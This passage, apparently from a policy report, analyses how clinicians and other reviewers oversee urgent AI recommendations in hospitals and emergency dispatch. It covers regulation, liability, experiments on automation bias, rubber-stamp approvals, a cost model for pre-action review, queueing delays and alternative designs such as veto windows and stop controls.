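| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
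| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Cooley also gives a deadline of August 2, 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which might include some used in public hospitals. A developer that lawfully sells a model of a system before the relevant date can keep selling it afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy an older triage system in 2029 that never had to meet the oversight rules. The regulation also weakened organizations' more general duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that their staff understand the AI they use.

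It is not obvious which date applies to a system that recommends who gets an intensive care bed. Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, explain that software supporting clinical decisions in intensive care usually counts as a medical device and as high-risk. They say that purely administrative tools, including some that inform resource allocation, typically don't count as medical devices. They describe predicting a patient's length of stay as administrative in one passage and as more clearly medical in another, which suggests that the line is hard to draw.

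Annex III separately lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems." This clearly covers software that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department, but a court might have to decide whether it also covers software for patients already in the hospital. A developer has an incentive to call its product a bed management tool, even though the product's recommendation could determine whether a patient lives.

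### Who answers for an AI-assisted decision

The AI Act sets duties for developers and hospitals but does not settle who must compensate a patient harmed by a particular decision. De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, describe AI as a support tool with no legal autonomy, so the system itself can't be responsible. Whether the clinician, the developer or the hospital is responsible depends on local law, the system's intended use and the degree of human oversight.

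If a patient dies, the doctor may be more exposed to blame for overriding the system's recommendation than for following it. The log will contain the rejected recommendation, and in hindsight the doctor's reasons may look like stubbornness. A doctor who followed a bad recommendation can point to the system's output, although that is a weak excuse if the chart plainly contradicted it. A cautious doctor might therefore approve a recommendation they doubt, to avoid being the only person to blame. Any tendency to defer to machines would add to this pressure.

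According to the Task Force, courts in some US states, including New York, treat compliance with clinical guidelines as evidence that a doctor acted properly, but not as conclusive proof. They could treat an AI recommendation the same way, though it deserves less weight than a public guideline because it may have no published reasoning and the next version of the system might give a different answer.

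For the same reason, lawmakers should not copy triage immunity by protecting doctors for following an AI system's recommendations. It would be better to protect doctors who check the specified facts and record an honest reason for accepting or overriding a recommendation. Immunity for following New York's guidelines would encourage doctors to apply a public rule consistently, but immunity for following a recommendation would encourage them to approve it, and the hospital would lose the independent judgment that it assigned a human to provide.

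Some reviewers have almost no chance to do that. A hospital might have one doctor click to approve 40 recommendations an hour without access to the original measurements. If a patient dies, the record will show that the doctor approved the recommendation. The hospital and the developer could then blame the doctor for an error the doctor had no realistic way to catch, so this kind of review protects them more than the patient.

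Ontario's plan divided responsibility more fairly. Triage officers were responsible for how they applied the protocol, and the central committee was responsible for the protocol itself. In a hospital that uses AI, the reviewer could be responsible for checking the facts they had time and authority to check. The hospital would be responsible for the workload, the training and the decision to use the system, and the developer would be responsible for defects and for limitations it failed to disclose. Courts won't necessarily divide responsibility this way, but a hospital can write the division into its policies and its contract with the developer in advance.

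To support later review, the hospital should keep more than the entries for a ventilator decision. It should also record the model version, the exact recommendation, the information on the reviewer's screen, how many cases were waiting and how long the reviewer had each one open. Twelve seconds on a case might suggest carelessness if the queue was empty, but with 40 cases waiting it suggests the fault lies with whoever set the staffing. Reviewers also need a way to record that they could not review a case properly, so that the hospital can't later present their click as informed approval.

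## How people review AI recommendations under time pressure

A log can record that a doctor approved an AI recommendation after twelve seconds, but not how many mistakes a doctor can catch in that time. A hurried reviewer may accept wrong advice, reject sound advice, or make the right decision too late. Most experiments focus on how often people accept wrong advice. But a safeguard against that can slow reviewers down or make them reject more sound advice, so a hospital has to weigh all three effects.

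### Accepting wrong advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Doctors need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumor cells. The study used a cutoff of 25 percent.

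The participants first judged the images alone. After a two-week break, they judged them again with estimates from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

The AI system reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But it did not help them judge whether a sample was above or below the cutoff. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert switched to the AI system's side of the cutoff. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, while 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

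Those 38 cases were about 7 percent of all assisted assessments, and they were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The mistakes were larger under the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4, but with so few cases this could be chance. The evidence that experts relied more on the advice under the countdown is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference.

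The 7 percent figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI system was right and could not have misled anyone. Experts therefore gave in more often than that when their first answer was right and the AI system was wrong. However, nobody repeated the task without AI. Some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, and the study would have counted some of those changes as the AI system's influence.

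*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier analysis of pathologists' estimates, found that time pressure made how far experts followed an AI system's advice depend less on how close the advice was to their own view. This suggests that hurried experts became less selective, and that a large disagreement with the AI system, which should prompt a second look, had less effect on them.

Other experiments counted only the cases where the advice was wrong, and their results look much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

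| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experienced experts relied less on the AI system, so hospitals have some reason to assign senior people to review. But they found that people who felt more confident while using the system relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that they checked the AI's recommendation.

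Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors were offered the original advice and scored 84.9 percent on average, while the other half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3 percent.

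If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by more than 20 points. Both groups had the same time limit, about twelve minutes per case, so the difference between them reflects the bad advice rather than time pressure. This suggests that much of the drop would remain without a time limit.

The trial used a model that is now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Reviewers therefore have fewer errors to catch, but each one may be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen hundreds of sound recommendations in a row, rather than the ten the radiologists had seen, has little reason to expect a bad one.

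### Rejecting sound advice

Doctors can also be too suspicious. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a vital signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and a blood pressure drug, then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system and said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low.

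The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent if requests for a senior opinion count as stopping them. They also stopped 29 percent of the safe ones. Nobody hurried them, and the researchers had planned for about seven minutes per patient.

A hospital would hardly use a system that gave unsafe recommendations a third of the time, and these rates look less good when unsafe recommendations are rarer. Suppose 5 of every 100 are unsafe. At the same rates, doctors would stop about 4 of those 5 and about 28 of the 95 safe ones, so seven of every eight interventions would block a safe recommendation. Some of these stops would be harmless, since the doctor may have another reasonable dose in mind, but when treatment is urgent, each unnecessary stop could delay care.

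Festor and colleagues told the doctors in their study that the system had never been tested on patients in real time, which may have made them more cautious. Doctors might stop fewer safe recommendations from a system they had used for months. The researchers also acknowledge that their unsafe doses were extreme, so doctors may catch fewer subtle mistakes.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37 percent more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but did not look more at the monitor or the patient's chart. They seem to have caught unsafe doses by recognizing from general knowledge that they were strange, rather than by checking them against the patient's data. Doctors could not use this method to catch a plausible recommendation that was wrong because a laboratory result had been overlooked.

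Asking for help was common, especially among junior doctors, who wanted a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors. Seeking a second opinion is a sensible response to doubt, but there may be no senior colleague free during a surge.

### What it costs to answer first

Making reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice is one way to protect their judgment. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 316 members of the public, who spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. The AI system recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 percent.

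Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Half of the participants had a timer showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 seconds to reconsider for those who had answered first. The timer turned red when the time was up, but participants could continue. In the table, "bad advice" includes recommendations of second-best medicines, and a second-best answer counts as half right.

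| Setup | Gave the same answer as bad advice | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timer | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| Advice first, timer | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Own answer first, timer | 44% | 55 | 76% |
| No AI, no timer | – | 86 | 66% |
| No AI, timer | – | 44 | 51% |

Time pressure raised the rate at which people matched bad advice from 41 to 59 percent among those who saw the advice first, and from 36 to 44 percent among those who answered before seeing it. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, so a reviewer who worked this way would get through about 65 cases an hour instead of 88.

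Under the timer, answering first raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People's answers matched bad advice 15 points less often, and 40 percent of the advice was bad. If people had given the best answer each time they avoided the bad advice, accuracy would have risen by roughly 3 to 6 points. Some people probably replaced the AI system's mistake with one of their own, or held on to a wrong first answer when the advice was right.

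Participants also varied widely around the average. Swaroop and colleagues split them into two halves by how often their answers matched bad advice. Under time pressure, the more reliant half were not significantly more accurate than the AI system alone, so their review added little. The less reliant half did better than both the AI system and people working without it.

A person's tendency to follow bad advice was fairly stable, and how often they followed it in the first ten minutes predicted how often they did in the last ten. In an exploratory analysis, the more reliant people solved 70 percent of hard puzzles under the timer when they answered before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 55 percent when they didn't. The others did about as well either way. A hospital could therefore test its reviewers in advance and require an independent answer only from those who need it, or only for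 difficult cases. That would save time, but nobody has shown that it works with doctors.

The effects of time pressure may also outlast the emergency. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off every five minutes. After working with the timer, people kept much the same pace without it. Reviewers who learn to approve recommendations quickly during a surge may likewise continue to do so, with less care than normal, even after they have their usual time for review again.

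Answering before consulting AI seems to help only when people have time to form a useful answer. Fu describes an experiment by Jiayin Zhi at the University of Chicago in which people wrote an argumentative essay from a set of documents. With 30 minutes, people who worked without AI for the first two-thirds, or throughout, wrote better essays than those who had it from the start. With only ten minutes, those who had AI from the start did better. Writing an essay is very different from working in intensive care, but a doctor with thirty seconds to assess an unfamiliar patient may be in a similar position to the people with ten minutes.

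### Explanations, uncertainty and extra time

Developers often try to help reviewers by explaining the AI system's reasoning. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not noticeably improve their accuracy. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

The way an interface presents advice can also affect how much people rely on it. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared an augmented-reality overlay, which let people see through obstacles, with an ordinary map. When the overlay included AI advice, people relied on that advice too much. People may find it harder to recognize that advice could be wrong when it seems to be part of the scene.

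An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can test it quickly. In the alien puzzles, the AI system named an intermediate symptom that led to its choice, and people could check it against the rules on the screen. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A sentence such as "creatinine rose from 1.1 to 3.4 overnight" gives a doctor something to look up, unlike a fluent paragraph about the patient's overall trajectory.

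Showing reviewers how uncertain an AI system is seems a sensible way to help them focus on the doubtful cases, but there is little experimental evidence that it works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that communicating uncertainty may be a prerequisite for effective oversight. In the simulated intensive care ward, one of the explanations described whether the recommended dose was much better or only slightly better than the alternatives, which is close to a statement of confidence. But the doctors did not look at the explanations more when the recommendation was unsafe. Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong, and a reviewer who skips the "certain" cases will miss any mistakes among them.

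Researchers disagree about the value of giving people more time after the AI's advice appears. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write in *From 911 to Hospital* that enough time lets people evaluate the advice and makes them less likely to follow it blindly. But Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* that people followed AI suggestions more when they had longer to make a final decision. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which more time helped people move away from the AI's answer and toward their own knowledge.

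These results may be compatible. Participants in the experiment by Cao and colleagues answered before they saw the advice. With only a few seconds left, the easiest course is to keep that answer. People who see the advice first have no answer of their own, so the easiest course is to accept the machine's. More time would then make people less likely to keep whichever answer came first, but it would improve decisions only if they used it to look at the evidence.

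*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends that doctors make their own assessment first, then pause if the AI system's output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. It also recommends that hospitals train doctors using deliberately wrong AI recommendations. The pause fits the evidence reasonably well because it adds time only when there is a conflict, but it would not help when the doctor and the system make the same mistake.

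### Oversight as a daily job

The experiments lasted minutes or hours, while real reviewers may do the work every day among many other tasks. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States about technology at each stage of a call, from dispatch to hospital handover. The clinicians worried that AI could be unreliable, miss the context of a scene, add steps, reduce their professional autonomy and create legal and privacy problems. They also feared that it would disrupt a crew's shared understanding of what is happening.

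These are opinions about AI that most crews do not yet use, so they don't measure error rates. Hou and colleagues also cite a simulation in which paramedics treated a cardiac patient under high stress. The paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but they communicated less well and remembered less about the case afterwards. Crews are therefore more likely to check urgent AI advice during an emergency if the check is short and they have practiced it.

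Reviewers also need to feel free to disagree. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments where an AI system recommends how urgently each patient needs care and the nurse makes the final decision. Nurses who felt they could question the system without fear of blame had a better opinion of using it. The survey did not measure whether these nurses caught more mistakes, and a good opinion of a system could make someone less critical of it.

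*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between a statistics learning assistant and 159 students, giving feedback on at least five a week. The work wasn't urgent, but it is unusual for a study to follow people who oversee AI as part of their ordinary work.

The tutors found the task repetitive and could not see whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases, which gave them a sense of community they valued. The tutors still doubted whether the work mattered, and their doubt was reasonable, since the lecturer updated the assistant with their feedback only once.

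With eight participants, the study can't show how often boredom leads to missed errors, but it suggests that a better screen can't make up for a missing connection between the reviewer and the system. To keep reviewers alert, a hospital could tell them each week which of their objections were right and what the developer changed as a result.

### Review in name only

Even willing reviewers can have too little time to check every AI decision. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

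Some organizations seem to have asked far less of their reviewers. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the US health insurer Cigna used software to find claims where the test or procedure did not match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50.

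Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings. It later added that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. These points matter for how much harm the denials did, but they don't explain how a doctor could have exercised medical judgment on a claim in 1.2 seconds.

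The journalist Yuval Abraham described the Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024). Six Israeli intelligence officers said anonymously that the system marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was male, and that he had "zero added value as a human." The officers also said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

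The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as tools that help analysts, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The army's account may differ from the officers' partly because it describes the rules rather than what officers say they did. An outsider can't settle the matter without the records of individual decisions.

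These times are not directly comparable to the 102 seconds that Washington's simulated triage teams typically spent on a patient. Cigna's 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so a doctor may have spent no time on most individual claims. The 20 seconds is one officer's recollection, and the 102 seconds is a median for a group discussion.

The tasks also differed. A triage team had to make a prediction from scratch, while the doctors and officers reportedly confirmed a decision that software had already prepared. No single minimum time makes a review meaningful, because the time needed depends on the task and on what the reviewer can see. Twenty seconds could be enough to check that a form has the right patient's name, but a reviewer who can't see the underlying intelligence couldn't properly investigate whether a stranger is a combatant even in twenty minutes.

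In all these cases, the reviewers reportedly did not examine the evidence that could have shown the software was wrong. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. By that standard, an organization should be able to say how many recommendations its reviewers stopped and how often they were right to do so. Review time is useful mainly for flagging reviews that were too short for anyone to have examined the evidence.

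### How the FDA treats urgent software

US law gives developers a reason to make their software easy to check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise clinicians from regulation as medical devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, a program must, among other things, let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them. A program that analyzes medical images, like the one in the pathology experiment, does not qualify even if it is easy to check.

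Urgency makes the requirement for independent review much harder to meet. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing this requirement because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the reasoning. An explanation that is adequate for a slower decision can therefore be inadequate for an urgent one.

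Suppose a program recommends a drug for long-term high blood pressure and shows the guideline and the patient's readings. The doctor can read both before the next appointment. If a similar program recommends a drug for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing and shows just as much information, the doctor may have only a minute to review it, so the developer can't count on the doctor to catch the program's mistakes.

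Software that counts as a medical device can still be used, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, so some of the checking happens before patients are waiting for treatment. This requirement doesn't give the doctor at the bedside more time or guarantee that the doctor will catch the remaining errors. A program that recommends who gets a bed may fall outside these rules if it counts as administrative software. The same uncertainty exists under the EU AI Act.

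The experiments mostly support the FDA's concern about time. Pathologists relied more on the AI system when they were hurried, and hurried puzzle solvers matched bad AI advice more often. But the intensive care doctors had several minutes and still did not go back to the chart when they saw an unsafe dose. Having time to review the evidence helps little if a doctor doesn't look at it. Even in ten seconds, a doctor may be able to check a single laboratory value if the system shows it, with its source, next to the recommendation.

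## Choosing when a human reviews an urgent AI recommendation

If a doctor reviews every urgent AI recommendation in a hospital, some patients will wait longer, even though checking one laboratory value takes seconds. Reviewers also change some correct recommendations to wrong ones. Whether a person should review a recommendation before anyone acts on it therefore depends on how often the AI system is wrong, how good the reviewer's judgment is, and how much harm the delay does.

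### A test for review before action

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected costs of their mistakes. The same approach can help decide whether a person should check the machine first. It needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the AI recommendation is wrong.
- d is the chance that review corrects a wrong recommendation.
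- f is the chance that review overturns a right one.
- H is the harm done if a wrong recommendation goes ahead.
- G is the harm done if the reviewer overturns a right one.
- D(t) is the expected harm from making a case wait for a time t.

Review prevents harm only when the recommendation is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, which is worth p × d × H per case on average. It causes harm when the recommendation is right and the reviewer overturns it, which costs (1 − p) × f × G. The wait affects every case, including those where the reviewer changes nothing. Review before action therefore reduces harm on average when

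p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × G + D(t)

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and waiting costs nothing, this simplifies to p > f / (d + f).

Suppose each case has only two possible answers and the reviewer is right 71 percent of the time, the median accuracy of Washington's simulated triage teams. Suppose also that the reviewer judges independently of the AI system and overrules it whenever they disagree. Then d is 0.71 and f is 0.29, so review helps only if the AI system is wrong more than 29 percent of the time. The reviewer's answer is always final, so 71 percent of final decisions are right however good the AI system is.

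Now suppose the review works like a procedural appeal, and the reviewer overrules the AI system only after finding a specific mistake, such as a wrong laboratory value. This might correct just 30 percent of the system's errors (d = 0.3) but overturn only 1 percent of its right answers (f = 0.01). The review would then help if the system was wrong more than about 3 percent of the time.

The table shows what each reviewer would do with 1,000 recommendations. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

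| AI error rate | Independent reviewer: errors corrected | Independent reviewer: errors created | Narrow check: errors corrected | Narrow check: errors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 284 | 6 | 10 |
| 5% | 36 | 276 | 15 | 10 |
| 10% | 71 | 261 | 30 | 9 |
| 40% | 284 | 174 | 120 | 6 |

The independent reviewer beats the narrow check only when the AI system is wrong more than about 41 percent of the time, and few hospitals would use such a system. Real reviewers usually see the AI's answer first, and automation bias then tends to make them overrule it less often, whether it is right or wrong, which lowers both d and f.

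A hospital also needs a fairly precise estimate of p. If a system makes no mistakes in 100 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The narrow check starts to help at about that rate, so 100 cases are too few to decide whether to use the check.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The intensive care doctors stopped 83 percent of unsafe doses and 29 percent of safe ones. If stopping a safe dose were as harmful as giving an unsafe one, their review would prevent more harm than it caused only when more than about 26 percent of the AI's doses were unsafe. But stopping a safe dose often does less harm. If it did a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to about 3 percent. Whether review is worthwhile can therefore depend as much on how harmful each mistake is as on the reviewer's skill.

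*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads financial documents. It shows that no single confidence threshold is best for every item, because errors differ in their consequences and reviews differ in cost and quality.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The paper treats a false alarm as three times as bad as having an expert review a prediction, and a missed warm day as 100 times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of safe water is worth checking when it has more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and a prediction of warm water only when that chance is above 33 percent.

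A hospital could likewise review only some recommendations. Yu and colleagues prove that sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI system on those cases. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 percent of all cases but in 40 percent of those it marks as uncertain. A reviewer who is right 71 percent of the time would make decisions worse by reviewing every case but could improve them by reviewing only the uncertain ones. However, cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for people. Washington's teams were least sure about patients with middling chances, so they may be less accurate on such a group than they are overall.

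### How a queue changes the answer

The wait includes the time before a reviewer gets to the case. The Washington teams reviewed a median of 23 patients in sessions of up to 90 minutes, or about 15 an hour. Suppose one such team reviews urgent AI recommendations in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around an average of four minutes. If the team can review μ cases an hour and an average of λ arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

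| Cases arriving per hour | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 12 minutes |
| 12 | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 60 minutes |
| 15 or more | Grows without limit |

At 14 cases an hour, the team could in principle keep up, but the average case takes an hour, of which the review takes only four minutes. When several cases arrive close together, the team has almost no spare time to catch up before more come. Variation in review times adds to the delay. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average would fall from 60 to 32 minutes under the queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to human review of AI output.

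These waits can reverse the result of the test. Suppose each minute of waiting does 0.1 percent as much harm as an uncorrected error, and the AI system is wrong 10 percent of the time. The narrow check is then worthwhile if the average total time, including the wait, is at most 21 minutes. If each check takes four minutes on average, it is just worthwhile at 12 cases an hour but not at 14. If each takes one minute, the average total time at 14 cases an hour is only about 1.3 minutes, and the check is clearly worthwhile. A short, narrow check overturns few right answers and also keeps the queue short.

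A hospital could also add a second review team, which would cut the average time at 14 cases an hour from 60 minutes to about five. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) considers another option, in which the AI system tolerates more errors and sends fewer cases to reviewers when they are overloaded. Sending only half of the 14 cases would cut the average time for those cases to 7.5 minutes, but more doubtful cases would go ahead unreviewed when the hospital was busiest.

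A system that refers unfamiliar cases to human reviewers can also send them more than they can handle. When Yu and colleagues tried their model at ten other river stations, its check for unfamiliar conditions flagged every case for review. This gave the lowest costs at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. In a hospital, a new disease could similarly send every patient's case to the reviewers just as they ran out of time.

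Reviewers may respond to a long queue by checking less, letting more low-risk and medium-risk cases through and spending less time even on the risky ones. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational, because time spent on one case delays all the others.

The hospital may not notice the change. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that organizations respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors can increase with the volume of work. Suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer who handles 10 cases an hour catches 30 percent of the errors. In 100 hours, the reviewer will catch 15 errors and miss 35. If the volume doubles and the hurry halves the catch rate, the reviewer will still catch 15 but miss 85, and a manager who counts only the caught errors would see no difference.

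### Four ways to involve a person

If approving every case would take too long, a hospital can involve people at other points. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What the person does | Delay before action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | Accepts or rejects each recommendation | The review and any queue | Approval can become a formality |
| Short veto window | Can block the action until a timer runs out | The length of the window | Silence counts as consent, even if nobody looked |
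| Pre-approved rule with later audit | Sets limits in advance and checks cases afterwards | Almost none | The audit may come too late for the first people harmed |
| Automatic action with a stop control | Halts the system when something goes wrong | Almost none | Harm continues until someone notices |

Variations on these options are already common in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), developers can make an agent pause for approval before consequential actions, show its results for review afterwards, or stop and ask for help when it detects a risk such as an irreversible step.

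Requiring a reviewer to approve each case suits actions that are hard to undo, provided the reviewer has time to look at the evidence. If approval is a formality, the system is in effect acting alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with wrong proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm. A hospital could use the same tests to estimate d, and add sound proposals to estimate f.

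A veto window limits the delay, but it delays every case for its full length unless someone approves the action early. Suppose the AI system is wrong 10 percent of the time and a person makes the narrow check on only half of the cases before the timer runs out. This halves the benefit, so the longest worthwhile window falls from 21 minutes to about 10. A hospital should therefore measure how often someone makes the check in time.

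With a pre-approved rule, people make most of the decision before the emergency. In Ghanem's (2026) *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an accountable person sets an "action envelope" that specifies which actions the machine may take at speed and within what bounds. People audit its actions afterwards, and every permitted action must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate. Triage scoring rules also settled much of the decision in advance, but reallocating a ventilator would not meet the reversibility requirement, because the patient who loses it will probably die.

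A stop control alone is a weaker safeguard. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator, who typically remains responsible for handling abnormal conditions. Someone who rarely intervenes must notice that something is wrong, understand it and act quickly. If that takes ten minutes and the system acts twice a minute, it will take 20 actions before anyone stops it. A stop control is therefore most useful when combined with limits on what the system can do in that time.

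Researchers disagree about what should determine when a human reviews an urgent AI recommendation. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match oversight mainly to risk. They would have people take part in medium-risk and high-risk decisions as they happen, and only supervise low-risk ones. They acknowledge that review can delay urgent medical decisions, but say only that oversight should be proportionate to the risk and impact. This doesn't settle what to do when a decision is both dangerous and urgent.

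Ghanem also compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, human approval is not a real option, and the organization must either let the machine act within tight limits or not automate the action at all. The machine can't take an action outside those limits, even if the action can't wait. This seems the better approach, although refusing to automate is safe only if a person can still act in time without the system. If no one can, the hospital has to count the harm of doing nothing.

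### An alert in intensive care

Most of the approved intensive-care AI devices that Freyer and colleagues identified support a clinician's decision and do not act on their own. One of them, the Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index, uses the pressure waveform in a patient's artery to predict that blood pressure will soon fall too low.

Such an alert should go straight to the nurse. Sending it through a separate reviewer would delay it and achieve little, because the nurse can check at the bedside whether the reading makes sense. The hospital could set a standing rule that pre-approves repeating a measurement and calling a doctor, since neither step is likely to harm the patient. A doctor would still have to approve any drug to raise the blood pressure, case by case.

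An alert can also go out of date while it waits in the queue for review. BIAlert Sepsis, another device on the list, updates its estimate of a patient's sepsis risk every 30 minutes. If an alert took an hour to reach a doctor, the system would have produced two newer estimates by then. False alarms take up staff time even when they lead to no treatment. A nurse who spends four minutes on each of 10 alerts an hour has 20 minutes left for everything else. The hospital should account for that lost care when it decides how sensitive to make the alerts.

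### Sending an ambulance

Suppose an AI system listens to emergency calls and recommends which ambulance to send and how urgently. The control room could send the ambulance at once under a pre-approved rule. A dispatcher would check the call while the crew was driving and could turn them back, so the review wouldn't delay the ambulance.

A recommendation to send nobody needs more caution because no crew will arrive to discover a mistake. A dispatcher should approve it first, and the system should request help at a much lower level of uncertainty than when it recommends sending an ambulance. As in the salmon example, a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm.

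Sending an ambulance is harder to reverse when it is the last one free. If the crew is 20 minutes away on a minor call when someone near its station has a cardiac arrest, turning back may not help. The rule could still allow the last ambulance to go at once to a suspected cardiac arrest but require approval for less urgent calls. The control room would need to write these exceptions in advance, with advice from people who know how far apart its stations are.

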